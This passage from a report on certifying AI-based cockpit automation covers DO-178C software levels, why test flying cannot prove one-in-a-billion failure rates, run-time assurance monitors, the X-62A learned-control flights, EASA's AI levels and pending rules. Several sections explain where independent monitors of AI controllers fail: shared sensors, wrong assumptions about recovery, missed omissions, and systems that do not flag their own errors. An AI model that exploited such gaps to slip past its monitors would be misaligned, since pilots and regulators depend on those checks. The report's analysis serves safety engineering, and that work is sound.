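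The check also has to be independent. If a management system proposes an engine shutdown and the lone pilot approves it, neither that system nor separate software that reads the same sensors can count as the second opinion.

Flying without an accident can't by itself prove that an event happens less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without the event, more than 100 times the total that the A330 and A340 had flown when Australian investigators examined Qantas Flight 72.

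Ordinary mistakes are common enough to measure. Airlines could run the monitoring and checking software on flights with two pilots, without letting it control anything, and compare what it catches with what the pilots catch. At the survey's rate, a million flight hours would include about 2,000 cases of subtle impairment. EASA's insistence on testing with two pilots first is therefore sensible, both as a precaution and because a second pilot is needed to reveal what the software misses.

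## Certification and independent safety monitors

A manufacturer cannot fly a new system for billions of hours before selling it, so regulators judge its safety mainly from its design. The manufacturer works out what each failure would do to the aircraft, shows that the worst failures are extremely rare, and develops the riskiest software under the strictest rules. This method works well for conventional avionics but poorly for software that learns its behaviour from data. Engineers have responded partly by adding an independent monitor that can take control away from the software in flight.

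### Severity, probability and software

The US rule 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers systems and equipment on large aircraft, requires failures with more severe effects to be less likely. The equivalent rule for small aircraft, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, describes this as "a logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between probability and severity. In August 2024 the FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* amended 25.1309 and standardised the criteria across flight controls, engines and other systems.

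Regulators assess software by how carefully the manufacturer developed it, not by a failure rate. Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random, which software does not do. A programming error is present from the first day, and every copy of the software makes the same mistake given the same inputs. The usual standard for development is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, and the level that applies depends on how severe a failure the software could cause.

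| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Test coverage of the code under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | Each condition shown to change the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | Each decision tested both ways |
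| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Each statement executed |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | None required |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | None required |

Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. At Levels A to C, engineers must be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement and each requirement forward to a test. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result while the other conditions stay the same. For example, suppose the software sounds a horn if the gear is up and either the flaps are out or the thrust is low. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, and testing four of them is enough to show that each condition can switch the horn on or off.

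According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on the FAA's guidance, the manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is unlikely and that no single failure can cause one. It must also deal with significant latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A dead autopilot disconnect button is a latent failure, because flights seem normal until a pilot needs to press it.

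### Why test flying cannot prove one in a billion

MathPages, a mathematics website, derives the catastrophic limit of one in a billion per flight hour from a requirement that any given failure should have less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. An aircraft with 100 failure conditions, each at that limit, would average one catastrophe every 10 million hours. According to Sassofia (2024), a training company, EASA defines the limit in words as a failure so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type.

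If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none falls exponentially with the hours flown. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a target, the tester has to fly for long enough that a system exactly at the target would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

**e^(−rate × hours) = 0.05, so hours ≈ 3 ÷ rate**

Showing through flight testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. Ten test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take 300,000 years to reach that total. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years, and a software update partway through could mean starting again. A more realistic programme of 2,000 hours without a failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 670 hours.

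Manufacturers reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours by combining parts whose failure rates they can measure. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures affect both channels at once, because of ice or a shared power supply, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. The result depends far more on whether the channels are independent than on how reliable each one is.

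### What learned components add

The usual kind of learned component is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights, sometimes millions of them, which a training program adjusts until the outputs match the examples. The code that does the arithmetic is short and easy to trace, and one test may execute every line of it, but engineers would learn almost nothing from that test about what the network does on other inputs. They also could not identify a requirement that explains why a particular weight is 0.42 rather than 0.43.

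In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that conventional requirements may not fully describe how such systems behave. It treats a machine-learning system's behaviour as inseparable from its data and training. Its alternative is "learning assurance", evidence that the data represent the conditions the system will meet and that the model performs well on cases outside its training. The developer must first define those conditions, called the operational design domain. For a system that finds runways with a camera, they might include the range of light, visibility, distance and angle of approach.

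EASA suggests dividing this domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Three variables divided into ten bands each produce 1,000 cells. With 20 variables there are 10^20, and a computer testing a million cells a second would take about three million years to check them all. A camera image contains thousands of values. Engineers can leave out combinations that never occur in flight, but they have to justify each omission.

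Formal verification can sometimes replace case-by-case testing with a mathematical proof that a network obeys a rule for every input in a range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early tool, Reluplex, which researchers used to check ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The method suits a small network whose inputs are a few distances, speeds and angles. It is much harder to use on a large network that processes images, partly because nobody can write down exactly which images contain a runway. A language model that chooses emergency procedures is even harder to verify, since both its inputs and the correct answers are difficult to specify.

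### Run-time assurance

If engineers can't prove that a complex controller always behaves safely, they can limit what happens when it doesn't. Run-time assurance is an independent monitor that watches the controller in flight and switches to a simpler, trusted one near a safety limit. The sequence repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, calculates a command.
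2. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, preferably from its own sensors.
3. It predicts how close the aircraft would come to the safety boundary if the trusted controller took over slightly later.
4. If the aircraft would still stay inside the boundary, the switch passes the complex controller's command to the control surfaces.
5. If not, the switch connects the trusted controller, which flies a simple recovery such as levelling the wings and climbing.

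The monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft can still recover. This calculation is much simpler than evaluating whether the command is a good one, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The F-16's ground collision system has the same structure, with the human pilot in place of the complex controller.

For a boundary above flat ground, the monitor should switch when:

**height ≤ floor + sensor error + (descent rate × delay) + (descent rate² ÷ (2 × pull-up acceleration))**

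The delay covers detection, switching and the time the aircraft takes to start responding. The last term is the height lost while the pull-up stops the descent. The numbers below are invented and are based on a one-second delay and an upward acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of a g.

| Heights in feet | Descending at 12 ft/s | Descending at 50 ft/s | Descending at 100 ft/s |
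|---|---|---|---|
| Floor the aircraft must stay above | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Allowance for sensor error | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lost during the delay | 12 | 50 | 100 |
| Lost during the pull-up | 9 | 156 | 625 |
| Height at which to switch | 271 | 456 | 975 |

Doubling the descent rate from 50 to 100 feet per second quadruples the height lost in the pull-up. A monitor with one fixed trigger height would therefore act too late in a steep dive or interfere with gentle descents.

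ASTM, an international standards organisation, published F3269 in 2017 as a practice for uncrewed aircraft and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems more generally. It describes how to combine a complex function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers are expected to provide much stronger evidence for these added parts than for the complex function. Following the practice is voluntary unless a regulator and a manufacturer agree to use it to show compliance. It can also save developers money, because they can retrain the complex controller without repeating all the work on the monitor.

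### Where a monitor falls short

The switching calculation works only if its assumptions about the recovery are correct. If ice halves the pull-up acceleration, the aircraft descending at 50 feet per second switches at 456 feet and bottoms out at about 94 feet, below the 200-foot floor but above the ground. The one descending at 100 feet per second switches at 975 feet but needs 1,350 feet to recover, so it hits the ground. A designer can prevent this by assuming a weaker pull-up, but the monitor will then intervene earlier on every flight, including those without ice.

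Needless switching is also dangerous. An aircraft on a normal approach descends at about 12 feet per second, so the monitor in the example would abandon every landing at 271 feet. The floor has to drop near a runway, and the monitor then needs a reliable way to confirm that the runway is there. It also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the boundary, the faulty controller may dive again, and control will keep switching between the two.

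A monitor that uses the same altimeter as the complex controller can't protect against a faulty altimeter. If the altimeter reads 500 feet too high, neither system will detect when the aircraft is too low. Separate sensors help, as long as a single cause, such as ice, can't disable them all at once.

These problems are more manageable for flying the aircraft than for operating its systems. An aircraft heading towards the ground can usually climb to safety. But a discharged fire extinguisher can't be refilled in flight, so a monitor has to block an incorrect discharge beforehand. Blocking is safe only if doing nothing is safe. When two fire detectors disagree, neither blocking an engine shutdown nor allowing it is clearly safe, so the monitor has no trusted fallback and has to leave the decision to the pilots.

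A monitor that only blocks dangerous commands also can't catch omissions. The language models in AeroCopilotBench failed mostly by leaving steps undone, so such a monitor would have rescued very few of their runs. Catching omissions requires a monitor that knows which step is due and by when. For a procedure already in the handbook, that monitor is close to a scripted program that could have carried out the procedure without a language model.

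### Learned control in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to fly experimental control software. In April 2024, DARPA announced that machine-learning agents had flown it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 the previous September. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The team made 21 test flights over about ten months and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time.

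Safety pilots on board could disable the agent but, according to DARPA, never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has automatic safety trips, which disengage the experimental software at set limits and restore the ordinary F-16 controls. This resembles run-time assurance, except that a human pilot flies the aircraft after the switch.

The flights show that a learned controller can manoeuvre a real fighter aggressively with other protections around it, but they are poor evidence of how often it would fail without those protections. Even 21 flights in a row without a pilot stepping in would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a need to step in on up to 13% of flights, and the software changed between flights. The safety pilots were also test pilots watching for exactly this kind of failure, unlike an airline pilot in the sixth hour of a night flight.

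### EASA's levels and who can override

EASA classifies AI-based systems into four broad levels by how they share decisions with people. An ordinary autopilot has no level because it is not AI under this scheme. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest concept paper, explains how the levels subdivide.

| Level | What the AI does | Role of the human | Override |
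|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | None directly | Nothing to override |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Makes every decision | Disregard it |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Makes every decision | Reject the suggestion |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help a person reach their goal | Directs and supervises | At any time |
| 2B | Acts as a teammate with a shared goal | Supervises, and keeps most of the responsibility | At any time |
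| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Safeguards it from a distance | When an alert calls for it |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None during the operation | None |

A cockpit management system that waits for consent would probably be Level 2A, and one that acts unless vetoed would be closer to 2B. The pilot's role changes most between 2B and 3A. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes an earlier version of the levels, in which the human at 3A supervises the system and overrides it when safety requires. In the latest version, the human steps in when the system raises an alert. A system that does not detect its own error will not alert the pilot, who may then never use the override available at Level 3A.

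For Level 3, the concept paper also introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do. This resembles run-time assurance and has the same weakness if the monitor shares sensors with the system it monitors.

The European Cockpit Association does not want any of this authority to pass to software yet, and told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority". That is reasonable for software advising two healthy pilots, but taken literally it would also rule out an AI-based emergency autoland, which would act only when nobody on board could make decisions.

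### Rules, proposals and guidance

Much of what EASA has published on AI is not binding. The most formal text so far is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain them on the ground and document each update.

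120magl's trade blog post *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions. Software with unrestricted control of the fuel to both engines would presumably be excluded. A designer might bring it into scope by adding a conventional interlock that prevents the software from shutting down the second engine, so that a software failure alone could not stop both.

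The public comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific fields such as airworthiness and flight operations, so the rules for cockpits will still be incomplete even if the first is adopted promptly.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and tests its objectives on examples including an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA states that the paper is not definitive or detailed guidance, but that the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects, where its objectives can become binding. According to EASA's AI roadmap, certification projects were already applying the first two concept papers through special conditions, requirements that a regulator writes for one design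 when the existing rules do not cover it.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from stored knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August. According to the blog post on the paper, it also covers language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be.

| Document | Type | Status |
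|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1309 | Binding rule | In force; amended in 2024 |
| Special conditions | Binding on one design | Already in use for AI projects in Europe |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Comments closed; responses pending in September 2026 |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Published in 2024 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| FAA guidance on 25.1309 | Guidance | Published in 2024 |
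| DO-178C and ASTM F3269 | Industry standards | Published; voluntary unless part of an agreed way to comply |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Plan | Published in 2024 |
| SAE-EUROCAE standard for AI | Draft industry standard | In preparation |

Guidance can matter nearly as much as a rule. The FAA's circular on 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, but a manufacturer that chooses another method has to persuade the regulator that it is as good. The same is true of DO-178C, so nearly everyone uses it.

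The FAA's AI roadmap is less detailed than EASA's papers. It sets out principles for working within the existing safety system, starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It also distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which change in service. EASA's proposal makes the same distinction by barring learning in operation. The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's levels, and it warns against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. EASA's approach gives manufacturers a clearer idea of the evidence they will have to produce, while the FAA's leaves more room for methods that nobody has developed yet but requires more negotiation over each project.

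SAE and EUROCAE, the US and European standards bodies, are drafting a joint process standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning. EASA expects to draw on it when defining acceptable ways to meet the agency's objectives. If US and European regulators both accept the finished standard, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence for both. Without it, each developer of a cockpit system that uses machine learning has to negotiate much of its own case with regulators.

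### Can an override justify weaker assurance?

A developer might argue that its automation needs less proof because a pilot can always override it. Certification already takes the crew's response into account to some extent. A failure that would be catastrophic with no crew response may be classified as major if the crew can easily handle it. This reclassification raises the permitted failure rate from one in a billion to one in 100,000 and lowers the required software level from Level A to Level C.

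The credit can be checked with simple arithmetic:

**accident rate = failure rate × share of failures the pilot does not correct**

If the automation fails once in 100,000 hours, pilots can miss no more than one failure in 10,000 if the accident rate is to stay at one per billion hours. A pilot who misses one in 100 still prevents 99% of the accidents, but the accident rate is 100 times too high. Boeing had classed unwanted activation of MCAS as major rather than catastrophic, but crews were unable to recover from it in two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

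Manufacturers could measure the pilots' share in a simulator. By the calculation used for test flying, a manufacturer would need about 300 trials with no misses to establish with 95% confidence that pilots miss fewer than one failure in 100, and about 30,000 to establish that they miss fewer than one in 10,000. Running 300 trials would be expensive but possible. Running 30,000 is not realistic, particularly as pilots who know that a test is coming will be unusually alert. A carefully tested override might therefore justify a hundredfold credit, but it is unlikely to justify a ten-thousandfold one.

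Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the failure does not make the pilot worse at handling it and that the pilot is alert. On the 737 MAX, misleading alarms made pilots worse at handling the failure, and the EASA reduced-crew study gives reason to doubt that a pilot flying alone will be alert. The trials therefore have to reproduce the whole failure with ordinary crews who do not expect it.

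The argument holds for some failures, such as an autopilot that slowly drifts off its heading in cruise while a separate alert sounds, because the pilot has minutes to notice and a working disconnect button. It fails if software lowers the nose at 200 feet, or shuts down the wrong engine because of a convincing but false fire signal. Since one cockpit management system could do all of these things, a developer has to justify each function separately. Functions where no pilot could react in time need full assurance or an independent monitor.

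Garmin, by contrast, argues for accepting lower reliability in emergency autoland because no pilot is available. Proposed Issue 03 contains a general version of this argument. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic.
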